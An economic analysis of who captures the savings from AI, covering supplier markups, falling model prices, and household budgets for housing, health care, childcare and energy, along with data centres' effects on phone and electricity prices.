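AI reaches households through several businesses. One designs the chips, another trains and runs a model on them, and a third, such as an insurer, uses the model to serve customers. Suppose the chips needed to process an insurance claim cost $1 to make, and each business doubles the price. The customer pays $8, compared with $1.33 if each business added only 10%. Competition between model companies could remove one of the doublings, but the customer would still pay about $4.

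The largest visible profits are in chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion of revenue in one quarter, or 56 cents per dollar of sales. Nvidia could have charged less than half as much and still covered its costs. But its customers have alternatives, such as TPUs, a rival type of AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

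AI model companies pay much of their revenue to suppliers of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Even when a model company earns little profit, its customers can still pay a large markup that is built into the price of the chips.

For most household purchases, whether savings reach consumers may depend more on the firms that use AI than on the firms that supply it. An insurer that replaces $20 of clerical work with $1 of AI saves $19 even if AI never gets cheaper. It will lower its premiums only if it would otherwise lose customers. Cheap AI might help new insurers enter the market and force premiums down, but falling prices for AI models are not evidence that this is happening.

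### How displaced workers can lose twice

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) examine what happens if one foreign company supplies AI to a whole economy, so that the fees firms pay for it leave the country. They think this could also approximate a country where AI profits stay at home but reach few people.

The main model has two sectors, neither of which trades abroad. In one sector, many firms sell slightly different products and choose whether to adopt AI. A firm that adopts it no longer needs unskilled workers but may still need skilled ones. The displaced workers move to the other sector, where each additional worker adds less to output than the one before, so their wage falls. Firms ignore this effect when deciding whether to adopt AI because each is too small to change wages.

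The AI supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit a firm produces and an access fee for using AI at all. The highest fees at which firms still prefer AI form what Athey and Scott Morton call the adoption frontier. Without an access fee, their condition simplifies to

$$p_X \leq u\,w_U,$$

where $p_X$ is the usage fee, $u$ is the unskilled labor that a unit would otherwise need, and $w_U$ is the unskilled wage after other firms have adopted AI. The supplier can charge up to the wages that AI saves, and it typically charges the maximum.

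For example, a tax return might need $10 of an accountant's time and an hour of a clerk's time at $20. With a markup of 1.25, the customer pays $37.50. Tax firms then use AI for the clerk's work, and clerks' hourly wage falls to $15 as they look for other jobs. The AI supplier can charge up to $15 per return, because above that firms would save money by rehiring clerks. At that fee the customer pays $31.25, or 17% less than before. If competition between suppliers kept the fee at $1, the customer would pay $13.75, or 63% less.

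The table shows the change in the clerks' real wage if their new wage is $15 in every case and the prices of other goods stay the same:

| Share of clerks' spending on services that AI makes cheaper | AI costs $1 per unit | AI costs $15 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14% | −22% |
| 50% | +10% | −18% |

In the first row, clerks lose when AI is cheap and lose more when the supplier raises its price. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". In the second row, clerks would gain from cheap AI, but they lose because the supplier has market power.

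In standard models, a higher price for AI can help displaced workers because firms switch some tasks back to people. In this model, adoption is all or nothing, so no firm rehires a clerk until the fee for AI exceeds the limit. A smaller increase only makes the product more expensive. Clerks' money wages may rise a little if some accountants move into the sector where clerks now work and make the clerks more productive, but clerks' real wages usually still fall.

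Limiting the usage fee alone may not help, because the supplier can raise the access fee instead. Athey and Scott Morton divide the overall effect on real income into three parts:

$$\frac{W_{\text{AI}}}{W_0}=\left(\frac{m_0}{m_{\text{AI}}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}}\frac{Y_{\text{AI}}}{Y_0}.$$

The first part is the benefit of a lower unit cost $m$ in the sector that uses AI, which receives a share $\alpha$ of household spending. The second is the loss of variety when an access fee $\phi$ is added to each firm's other fixed costs $F$. If the fee doubles a firm's fixed costs, the same total spending supports half as many firms. The loss of variety matters less when $\sigma$ is high, meaning that customers readily switch between products. The last part is the change in national income $Y$, measured relative to prices in the other sector. High fees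 reduce this income by sending money abroad.

Much of this depends on AI having a single supplier. If two companies sold equally good AI, each could win all the customers by charging slightly less, and the fee would move toward cost. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models and fast followers might lower the fee in this way. They also warn that regulators who push AI profits too low could weaken the incentive to develop better AI. Their economic model has a constant markup for the firms that use AI, so it leaves out the possibility that those firms keep the savings.

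### How fast AI is getting cheaper

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 now would cost $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), Emberson and Roodman found a similar rate since 2023 by tracking the cost of completing tasks. Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) suggested very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year for a given capability, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same range for models that offered the best performance for their price.

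Zhu finds a much slower decline. He compares list prices per token (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and adjusts them for the models' benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, these adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The whole decline came in 2025.

Zhu finds that companies rarely cut the price of an AI model they already sell, and instead release a better one at a similar price. A price index that included only existing models would fall by just 7% a year. New entrants caused the largest drops. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, accounted for about a third of the drop in February 2025.

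Prices per token can miss savings from using fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's example, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025. By December, a newer model needed only 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Zhu could not establish a decline in the cost of completed tasks, but his data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data, so his result does not refute the estimate of a faster decline.

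The estimates also depend on which AI a buyer wants. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most capable models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models have grown larger and reason for longer. A household satisfied with last year's AI can get it much more cheaply, while a company that always needs the best may pay more.

Costs can fall faster than prices, so falling prices alone do not show that competition is working. Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence by looking separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since many companies can offer the same open-weight model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices of closed models fell slightly faster than those of open-weight models, which suggests that their owners accepted thinner margins. Better algorithms contributed most of the overall decline, about threefold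 a year. Model companies therefore seem to have passed on their savings at least through November 2025, when the data end.

### Whether rivals can keep prices down

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A company that raises prices for its closed models therefore risks losing customers who would accept an open model that is a few months behind.

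Competing closed models also put pressure on prices. The independent tester Artificial Analysis reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's new model did about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo was therefore between seven and eight times cheaper per task solved, before counting the time people spend finding and fixing its additional failures.

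An article in New Left Review argues that AI companies are charging less than their costs to attract customers and will raise prices once switching has become too expensive. Business customers could face this problem if they rebuilt their work around one supplier's agents. But the strategy works only if customers cannot easily move to a similar model, and open-weight models make switching easier. The argument would be more convincing if prices rose for existing customers while the cost of running equivalent open models kept falling.

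AI prices can fall rapidly while Nvidia remains profitable. Even if chips were the only cost of AI and Nvidia gave up its entire profit, the one-time saving would equal about four months of price declines at Epoch AI's rate, or 20 months at Zhu's. Continued progress would soon matter more to buyers than Nvidia's margin. The margin still determines who receives a very large amount of money in the meantime, and it could matter more if technical progress slowed.

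### Who would pay the profits that investors expect?

The economist Dean Baker thinks that AI companies' share prices make sense only if their future profits are implausibly large. In *When Does the AI Bubble Burst?* (2026), he calculates that Nvidia would need to earn 25% or 30% of all corporate profits in 2036 to satisfy investors who expect its shares to return 15% or 20% a year.

At the rate of its latest reported quarter, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year. A return of 15% a year multiplies an investment by four in ten years, and 20% multiplies it by about six. By a rough calculation, Nvidia would have to earn between $1.1 trillion and $1.6 trillion a year by 2036 to give shareholders those returns, if it paid negligible dividends and its shares kept trading at the same multiple of profits. For comparison, Khosla puts all US pay for labor at about $15 trillion, although Nvidia's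 customers are spread around the world.

Someone would have to pay these profits. Wilkins's *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance* summarizes another essay, in which Baker argues that either AI has to bring in enormous amounts of new money or other companies' profits have to collapse. If those profits collapse, the other companies' shareholders would pay. If AI brings in new money instead, much of it could come from wages that employers no longer pay. If AI saves an employer $100 in wages, and AI suppliers take $60 of that and the employer keeps $10, only $30 is left for lower prices. The more the suppliers take, the less customers gain, unless AI also creates valuable new products.

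Baker does not expect AI companies to earn the profits investors hope for. In an interview with Graham and Janis (2026), he said that the people promoting AI could get rich from high share prices without ever earning huge profits. He thinks cheaper Chinese models could end the boom. His *A Quick Note on the AI Bubble* cites a report that Chinese companies charge $2–3 per million output tokens while US companies charge $15. If such competition prevents the expected profits, shareholders will lose money because customers are getting AI cheaply. High valuations reflect investors' hopes, so they are only weak evidence of how much profit investors will keep.

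Baker also argues that an AI boom big enough to justify current share prices should make workers better off. Baker calculates that if workers in 2035 were 10% more productive than forecasters now expect, the government could raise the Social Security tax by four percentage points and still leave them with 6% more after tax. This holds only if workers' pay rises with their productivity, which a high AI fee or a falling labor share could prevent.

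A collapse in valuations could hurt people who own no shares. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, says shareholders' gains have supported consumer spending. Wilkins reports Baker's finding that labor compensation fell from 75–76% of consumption before the pandemic to below 72% in late 2025. Baker estimates the gap at about $1 trillion a year, or 3% of GDP, and thinks losing that much spending would be enough to cause a recession. Wilkins treats the falling ratio as evidence that AI is pushing down wages, but the ratio would also fall if wages stayed the same and shareholders spent more.

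### How much innovators kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology went to innovators as profit beyond a normal return on their investment and risk. He put the share at about 2.2% for US businesses outside farming after the Second World War, according to NBER's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

Nordhaus estimated that inventors captured 7% of their inventions' benefit to society in the first year and that their extra profit then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on their ideas. An invention worth $100 a year to society would earn its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 94 cents in the tenth. The rest would go to others, mostly through lower prices.

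Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to the dot-com boom. Computer, software and telecommunications companies gained about $6 trillion in market value between 1995 and 2000. That gain would have been justified if they could keep 90% of the benefits of their innovations, but at the historical share, the justified gain was only $400 billion. He suspected that investors had overestimated how much the companies could keep, which is close to what Baker now says about AI.

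AI models resemble the industries in which innovators keep little, because they are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and competitors catch up within months. Nvidia fits this pattern less well. If its current annual profit were mostly extra profit and amounted to 7% of the benefit from its chips, that benefit would be about $3.7 trillion a year, or 11% of US GDP by Baker's figures. This seems too high for what AI has delivered so far, so Nvidia is probably keeping a larger share than innovators usually did. However, its customers are also paying for benefits they expect in later years, and Nordhaus's estimate is an average that includes industries such as pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let companies keep much more.

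Consumer surplus is the buyers' share of the benefit, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay. If someone values an AI tutor at $50 a month and pays $20, the surplus is $30. If the price drops to $5, the surplus rises to $45, but only $15 of that is money the household can spend on something else. Zhu stresses that his price index does not measure gains in consumer surplus. A large consumer surplus from AI would mean people's lives had improved, but it would not help a displaced worker pay the rent.

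Nordhaus's 2.2% is also a poor measure of capital's share of income, because it leaves out the normal return on investment. After-tax profits of nonfinancial corporations averaged 5.9% of their capital over four decades, and extra profits from innovation made up only about 0.2 percentage points of that. If an AI economy uses far more capital, its owners could receive most of the income even while innovators keep almost none of the value of their inventions. In Nordhaus's 2021 growth model, capital does eventually receive nearly all income, but wages still grow rapidly. Athey and Scott Morton reply that workers might not benefit from that growth if the things capital produces remain expensive.

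## Whether housing, care and energy will get cheaper

Competition can pass savings on to consumers only where costs fall, and AI is likely to save far more on software than on rent. The average US household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), and about a third of it went on housing. Housing and food together took 46.9%, the largest share in 15 years, according to *Americans now spend nearly half of their budgets on food and housing* (Hong, 2026).

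### What poor and rich households buy

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025) reports that in 2024 households in the lowest income fifth spent an average of $35,046, and those in the highest spent $150,342. For most items, Meyers, Paulin and Thiel give only the change in each fifth's spending since 2023, in dollars and in percent, so we can only estimate each item's share of the total.

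| Share of spending | All households, 2025 | Lowest fifth, 2024 | Highest fifth, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, including utilities | 33.9% | 42% | 29% |
| Transport | 16.5% | 15% | 16% |
| Food | 13.0% | 16% | 11% |
| Health care | 7.9% | 10% | 7% |
| Education | 1.9% | 2% | 3% |
| Pensions and personal insurance | 12.4% | 2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 14.4% | 14% | 15% |

Much of the difference in housing's share of spending between the lowest and highest fifths comes from counting pension contributions as spending. If pensions and personal insurance are excluded, housing is about 43% of spending for the lowest fifth and 36% for the highest.

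The spending data don't list energy as a separate category. Utilities were 6.0% of average spending in 2025, though this includes water and phone bills, and vehicle fuel was 3.1%. In 2021, household electricity and gas took up about two percentage points more of the lowest fifth's spending than of the highest fifth's, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The lowest-income fifth of households spends about twice its pre-tax income, partly because it includes retired people living on savings and students who borrow. Costs therefore look heavier as a share of its income than as a share of its spending. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises* puts this group's food spending at $5,498 in 2024, which was 33% of its income but 16% of its spending.

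Very poor households also find it hard to cut back on housing. The poorest tenth spent $13,295 on it in 2024, according to FRED's *Expenditures* series, only about 10% less than the average for the poorest fifth.

### What has become cheaper so far

US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year between 2006 and 2023. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, medical care and food prices rose by about 3.0% a year, housing by 2.9%, and recreation, which includes televisions and toys, by only 1.25%. At those rates, medical care becomes 66% more expensive over 17 years and recreation 24%.

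Education and communication prices rose by just 1.3% a year, but that category combines tuition and childcare with phones and computers. Tuition and childcare prices have risen faster than most others for decades, while electronics have become much cheaper, especially after statisticians adjust for improvements in quality.

This mostly fits the Baumol effect, since care and teaching take a lot of human time. Food fits less well, because its price rose faster than average even though farms use very little labor. As with corn chips, much of the price of food pays for work done after the harvest.

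### Housing

Official housing figures include furniture and appliances, which machines already make well. Average spending on these fell from $2,701 in 2021 to $2,355 in 2025. Over the same period, spending on shelter (mainly rent and the costs of owning a home) rose by a third, to $17,626.

Robots could make new homes cheaper to build. Suppose a house near Kansas City costs $300,000, including $100,000 for construction labor, $110,000 for materials, $40,000 for design, permits and financing, and $50,000 for land. If robots cut labor costs by 80% and material costs by 40%, the house would cost $124,000 less, a saving of 41%. In a city where expensive land raises the price of the same house to $1 million, saving $124,000 would lower the price by 12%.

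Buyers in that city might not even get the 12%, because cheaper construction lowers prices only where people can build more homes. If the city caps the number of new homes, their price depends on what buyers are willing to pay. A developer who expects to save $124,000 on construction can offer that much more for the site, and competing developers will bid until the landowner gets the whole saving.

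AI can prepare permit applications and check plans against building codes, but local governments and voters still decide how much housing to allow. Many of them have a reason to allow little, because cheap new homes would help tenants but reduce the value of homes nearby. About 65% of US households own their homes, and Trammell and Patel estimate that real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

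Lower house prices don't necessarily make housing cheaper for people who borrow. The median sales price of US houses fell by 0.9% over 2024, but spending on owned homes rose by 7.0%. Meyers and colleagues mention high mortgage rates as one reason for higher housing spending. If AI speeds up growth, interest rates could rise further. A buyer who borrows $300,000 at 6% pays $18,000 in interest in the first year. If house prices fell by 30% and the mortgage rate rose to 9%, the buyer would borrow $210,000 and pay $18,900.

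### Health care

In his AI Frontiers essay, Benjamin Jones expects AI to make clinical decisions much cheaper, because it is already good at reading medical images, diagnosing illness and writing up records. But he thinks patients will still need people to treat them, because robots that can insert IV lines, manage emergency bleeding, change bedsheets and move patients around hospitals are far off.

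Suppose a hospital stay costs $1,000, of which $150 pays for diagnosis, $250 for administration, $400 for hands-on care and $200 for drugs and the building. If AI makes diagnosis and administration 80% cheaper, the stay costs $320 less. If hospitals then have to pay 20% more for nurses and other staff because wages are rising elsewhere, the saving shrinks to $240. Better diagnosis may also find more illnesses to treat, which is good for patients but could increase total spending.

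Jones also lists insurance appeals among the work that robots won't do soon. This seems too cautious, since appeals are mostly reading and writing. But if hospitals and insurers both used AI to dispute bills, longer disputes might use up some of the savings.

Licensing also limits the saving. If only doctors can legally prescribe a drug, a patient has to pay for a doctor's time even when AI has chosen the right drug. The doctor might need two minutes instead of fifteen, so the visit could become much cheaper, but not free.

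Households would notice many of these savings only indirectly. In 2025 they spent an average of $6,470 on health care, and $4,310 of that was for insurance. Premiums would fall only if insurers passed on their savings. Employers and governments also pay for a large part of US health care, so lower costs might lead to higher wages or lower taxes instead.

### Childcare and education

A carer who earns $20 an hour and looks after four toddlers costs $5 per child per hour. At 45 hours a week for 50 weeks, that is $11,250 a year per child, before rent, food and administration. AI can handle the bookings and bills, but the $5 hourly cost stays the same unless each carer looks after more children or a machine replaces the carer. If rising wages elsewhere raise the carer's pay to $30, the yearly cost per child rises to $16,875.

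Hong cites an Urban Institute estimate that US families with two young children pay $6,600 more a year for childcare than they did a decade earlier. This increase hardly shows in average household budgets, because most households have no small children. Those averages also miss the lost income of parents who stay at home because daycare would cost more than they could earn. Such a family spends nothing on childcare but could gain a whole salary if it became affordable.

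Education should be easier to make cheap, because an AI tutor can explain algebra at any hour for almost nothing. But schools also look after children while their parents work, which still takes adults. Selective universities charge partly for places that other applicants failed to get, and better software does not create more of them.

Richer households would save more money if education got cheaper. The highest-income fifth of households spent $4,492 on it in 2024, according to FRED, while the lowest-income fifth spent roughly $800.

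### Energy, transport and food

Suppose a household pays $150 a month for electricity, of which $80 covers generation and $70 covers the grid and the utility's other costs. If robots made solar panels and batteries so cheap that generation cost 75% less, the bill would fall by $60, or 40%. If generation were free, the household would still pay $70 a month.

Robots could dig trenches and string cables, but power lines would still need permits and landowners' consent. Regulators usually let grid companies recover the cost of past investments over decades, so customers would keep paying for old equipment after new equipment became cheap.

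Robots could build cheaper cars and drive them more safely. The average household spent $5,023 on buying vehicles in 2025 and $4,765 on other vehicle expenses such as insurance and repairs. Spending on vehicle insurance rose by 12.3% in 2024. To explain the rise, Meyers and colleagues cite reports of more dangerous driving, costlier accidents and a shortage of mechanics. They also blame more advanced parts, which cost more to repair. Self-driving cars could reduce accidents but make each repair more expensive.

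Robots could lower grocery prices by taking over trucking, packaging and shelf-stocking, and they could lower restaurant prices by cooking and serving. The lowest-income fifth of households spends about 30% of its food budget on eating out, compared with over 40% for the highest-income fifth, so cheaper restaurant meals would help richer households somewhat more.

### What this could do to the whole basket

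The table below compares two cases of partial automation. In one, AI makes only cognitive work cheaper, such as diagnosis, teaching, design and paperwork. In the other, capable robots also do much of the physical work. The price cuts are guesses, so the results are only illustrative. The shares leave out pensions and personal insurance.

| | Share, lowest fifth | Share, highest fifth | Price cut, cognitive work only | Price cut, with robots |
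|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and utilities | 43% | 36% | 5% | 25% |
| Food | 16% | 14% | 5% | 40% |
| Transport | 15% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Health care | 10% | 8% | 20% | 50% |
| Education | 2% | 4% | 30% | 50% |
| Everything else | 14% | 18% | 15% | 50% |
| **Whole basket, lowest fifth** | | | **8%** | **38%** |
| **Whole basket, highest fifth** | | | **9%** | **40%** |

With cognitive AI alone, a typical household in the lowest fifth would be worse off if its income fell by more than 8%. With robots also available, it could lose up to 38% of its income and still afford the goods and services it bought before. Cheaper cognitive work helps these households little because so little of their spending goes directly to it.

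The result depends most on housing costs. In the case with robots, the lowest fifth would save 48% if housing costs halved, 27% if they stayed the same and less than 6% if they rose by half. If housing costs rise, poor households may therefore be unable to afford much more, even with cheap robots, food and medicine.

### Why prices have risen faster for the poor

In these illustrations, poor and rich households save almost the same share of their spending. In recent decades, however, prices have risen faster for poor households, which economists call inflation inequality. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, prices rose by 2.66% a year for the lowest-income fifth of households between 2006 and 2023 and by 2.38% for the highest-income fifth. Over the 17 years, the total increases were 56% and 49%.

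The gap in inflation between low- and high-income households is wider when the index accounts for people switching to things that have become relatively cheaper. By that measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that inflation between 2006 and 2022 averaged 2.50% a year for the lowest-income fifth of households and 2.09% for the highest.

Housing is one reason inflation was higher for the poor. Housing prices rose by 3.05% a year for the poorest fifth and 2.72% for the richest. Rent also takes up a larger share of the poorest fifth's spending, by almost 11 percentage points compared with the richest. Medical care prices rose a little more slowly for the poor.

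The economist Xavier Jaravel found another cause in data from US shops. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019) estimates that, after adjusting for quality, inflation between 2004 and 2015 was about 0.65 percentage points a year lower for high-income households than for low-income ones. As the rich got richer, manufacturers launched more products for them, and the extra competition held down the prices of what rich households buy.

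This could happen again on a larger scale if the owners of AI receive most of the new income, because firms would have more reason to design products for them. AI might also counteract this trend by making it cheaper to develop products for people with little money. An AI legal adviser, for example, costs about as much to run for a tenant facing eviction as for a landlord.

Inflation inequality matters especially for people on government benefits. Social Security, the US public pension, rises each year with an average price index, and its 3.2% increase contributed to the lowest fifth's income growth in 2024. Suppose average prices rise by 2% a year but housing costs rise by 5%. If a retired tenant spends 60% of her budget on housing, her costs would rise by about 3.2% a year. If her pension rises by 2% a year, it will buy about a fifth less after 20 years, even though it has kept up with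 official inflation.

### Would rich owners outbid everyone for homes?

Rising housing costs are the main threat to poor households in these calculations. Very rich capital owners could drive up housing costs by outbidding everyone else, but whether they do depends more on how many homes they want than on how rich they are.

Suppose a town has 100 similar apartments and 130 families who each want one. The keenest family would pay $2,990 a month, the next $2,980, and so on down in steps of $10. Landlords can fill all 100 apartments at a rent of about $2,000, the most the hundredth family will pay. If the ten keenest families become a thousand times richer but each still wants one apartment, the rent does not change. If each instead takes three, the rent rises to about $2,200 and 20 other families have to leave.

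If instead the incomes of all 130 families double and they become willing to pay twice as much, the rent doubles to $4,000. In a town that can't build more housing, widely shared income gains may therefore raise rents more than a few enormous fortunes do.

The richest 1% of US households number about 1.4 million. If each took five more homes and left them empty, they would remove about 7 million homes, or 5% of those people live in. If nobody built more and a 1% rise in rents made people use 0.5% less housing, rents would rise by about 10%. That would hurt tenants, but it is much smaller than the 50% increase that would cancel most of the gains from robots.

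Trammell and Patel don't expect the very rich to compete for ordinary houses. They argue that most of an ordinary house's value comes from an aging building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less. Land alone can be so cheap that the price of a median US house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They allow that land could eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

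Rich investors might also buy houses to rent out, but tenants would still live in them. Under full automation, Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5%, which would make existing houses less attractive to investors. Ignoring upkeep and future rent increases, a house that rents for $20,000 a year is worth $400,000 to someone who wants a 5% return and $100,000 to someone who can get 20% elsewhere.

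High returns elsewhere create a different problem for tenants, because they discourage building. If investors require a 5% return, a $300,000 house has to bring in $15,000 a year in rent. If they require 20%, that rent is enough only if the house and its land cost no more than $75,000. Robots would therefore have to make the house and land together 75% cheaper just to keep the rent on new homes from rising.

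Trammell and Patel's argument is also weaker for cities where land is scarce. Under full automation, nobody would have to live near a job, so a family living on transfers could move somewhere cheap, though it might have to leave friends and relatives behind. Under partial automation, nurses, carers and cooks would still have to live within commuting distance of the people they serve. If their richest customers cluster in cities like New York and San Francisco, being near other people could become more valuable.

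If a tenth of the richest 1% of US households each bought a second home in one such city with a million homes, they would take about 14% of its housing. Families who already own a home there could stay, perhaps with higher property taxes, but tenants would have to compete for the remaining homes.

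## What the AI boom has done to household costs so far

The AI boom has raised some prices households pay and lowered others, and the increases are much easier to measure. AI companies are buying memory chips and electricity faster than suppliers can add capacity, so households have to compete with data centers for both.

Most of the recent inflation has causes other than AI. US consumer prices rose by 22.0% over five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, attributes September's 0.6% increase to fuel. The effect of AI is clearest in the few products that data centers and households both use.

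### Memory chips and cheap phones

Phones and computers need DRAM, which holds the data they are using, and NAND, which stores files. Data centers need large amounts of both, and new memory factories take years to build, so when AI companies order more, prices rise until other customers buy less. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

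IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. These figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025 and $585 in 2026. In August, IDC analysts had forecast nearly the same rise for 2026 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*).

The average phone price is rising partly because cheap models are disappearing, as GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, or 42% of the total. IDC expects only about 180 million in 2027, or 19%. If those phones cost $150 on average, this shift alone would raise the average price by about 27% over the two years, out of a total rise of 50%. The 27% figure is somewhat too high, because some phones leave the under-$200 group only when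 their own prices rise.

For a household that replaces two phones every three years, an extra $130 per phone comes to about $87 a year, or 0.1% of average household spending. The increase matters more to someone who wanted a $150 phone and now finds nothing below $220, since they have to pay 47% more or keep their old phone. IDC expects shipments of Android phones, which include most cheap models, to fall by 15.8% in 2027, compared with 2.8% for iPhones.

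Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that memory costs are pushing affordable computers out of the market. IDC expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027.

### How a data center can lower or raise other people's bills

Americans paid an average of $217 for electricity in July 2026, the highest monthly figure yet, according to Heatmap's *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (2026). Air conditioning raises July bills, so the yearly change is more informative. It was about 5%, according to government data cited in ABC News' *Ahead of midterms, backlash grows over soaring electricity bills* (2026). Electricity prices rose 0.9% in October alone, but a gap in last year's data prevents most yearly comparisons for that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026).

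Data centers are only one possible cause of rising electricity prices. In *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher*, Martucci (2026) summarizes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that also attributes higher rates to spending on power lines, much of it to prevent wildfires. In February, Sadasivam and Aldern (2026) concluded in *What's behind your eye-popping power bill?* that the main cause varied by region and was probably not yet data centers.

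A new data center can even reduce other customers' bills. Customers pay for electricity and share the cost of the grid, much of which stays the same no matter how much electricity they use. Regulators usually divide the grid's cost among households, businesses and industry according to how much electricity each group uses, especially when demand is highest.

Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on its grid and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), and every customer pays the same price per kWh. Data centers then buy another 2 billion kWh:

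| | Grid cost per year | Grid cost per kWh | Power cost per kWh | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | $600 million | 6 cents | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| Grid and power plants have room to spare | $600 million | 5 cents | 6 cents | 11 cents |
| The utility has to build new lines | $840 million | 7 cents | 6 cents | 13 cents |
| The grid has room but power is scarce | $600 million | 5 cents | 8 cents | 13 cents |

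If the data centers paid for the new lines but nothing toward the old grid, everyone else would still pay 12 cents. Other customers gain only if the data centers also pay part of the old grid's costs and don't make power much more expensive. The consultancy E3 likewise argues in a 2026 paper on large electricity users that data centers can ease pressure on rates under the right system conditions and rate structures.

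The rules for dividing grid costs among customers can also raise household bills. If a utility bases grid charges on use in a few peak hours, a data center can run its own generators in those hours and leave more of the cost to others. If the data center closes early, other customers may have to finish paying for lines built to serve it, unless its contract requires it to keep paying.

### What data centers have done to electricity prices

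Economists disagree about how the AI boom has affected household costs. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centers lowered the average household's electricity rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Virginia, where data centers use over a fifth of the electricity, had roughly average rate increases. California had little data-center growth but some of the largest rate increases, mainly because of wildfire costs.

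Companies may build data centers in states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, which would hide price increases that the data centers cause. To avoid this bias, Watten and colleagues predict data-center growth from the length of highways planned for each state in 1947. The method works only if, after accounting for each state's population and GDP, those highways did not affect electricity prices except through data centers. That is hard to verify, since highways also influenced where factories and suburbs were built.

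*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite effect in utilities' records from 2010 to 2024. It estimates that data centers' arrival raises residential rates by 2.1%, and by less where existing equipment gets more use. *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices* (Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci, 2026) finds much larger effects since the AI boom began. It estimates that one very large data center raises local prices by 4% and ten raise them by 13%, with households paying more of the increase than businesses.

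Watten and colleagues compare whole states, while the other two teams compare individual utilities, so purely local increases may explain some of the disagreement. All three results are compatible with a new user adding much less to others' costs when there is spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result.

Those limits have already appeared in PJM, the electricity market that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/2025 to $269.92 for 2025/2026 and $325.00 for 2028/2029, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). A temporary cap kept the price from rising further in the last three auctions.

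If a household uses 3 kilowatts at peak times and its utility passes on the full cost, its monthly capacity charge rises from under $3 to about $29. PJM's independent market monitor attributes 46% of the charges in the last four auctions, or $29.4 billion, to data centers, Utility Dive reports. At that share, data centers would account for about $13 of the household's monthly charge. The higher prices took effect in June 2025, after the period covered by Watten, Meeks and their colleagues' data.

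In the December 2025 auction, the monitor traced $6.5 billion of the cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones that did not exist yet, according to Utility Dive. Households could therefore pay for power plants to serve data centers that never open.

Dividing grid costs fairly does not prevent this kind of increase. AEI, a free-market think tank, cites a Virginia legislative review that found the state's rates "appropriately allocate costs", including to data centers. But when power is scarce, every customer pays the higher price.

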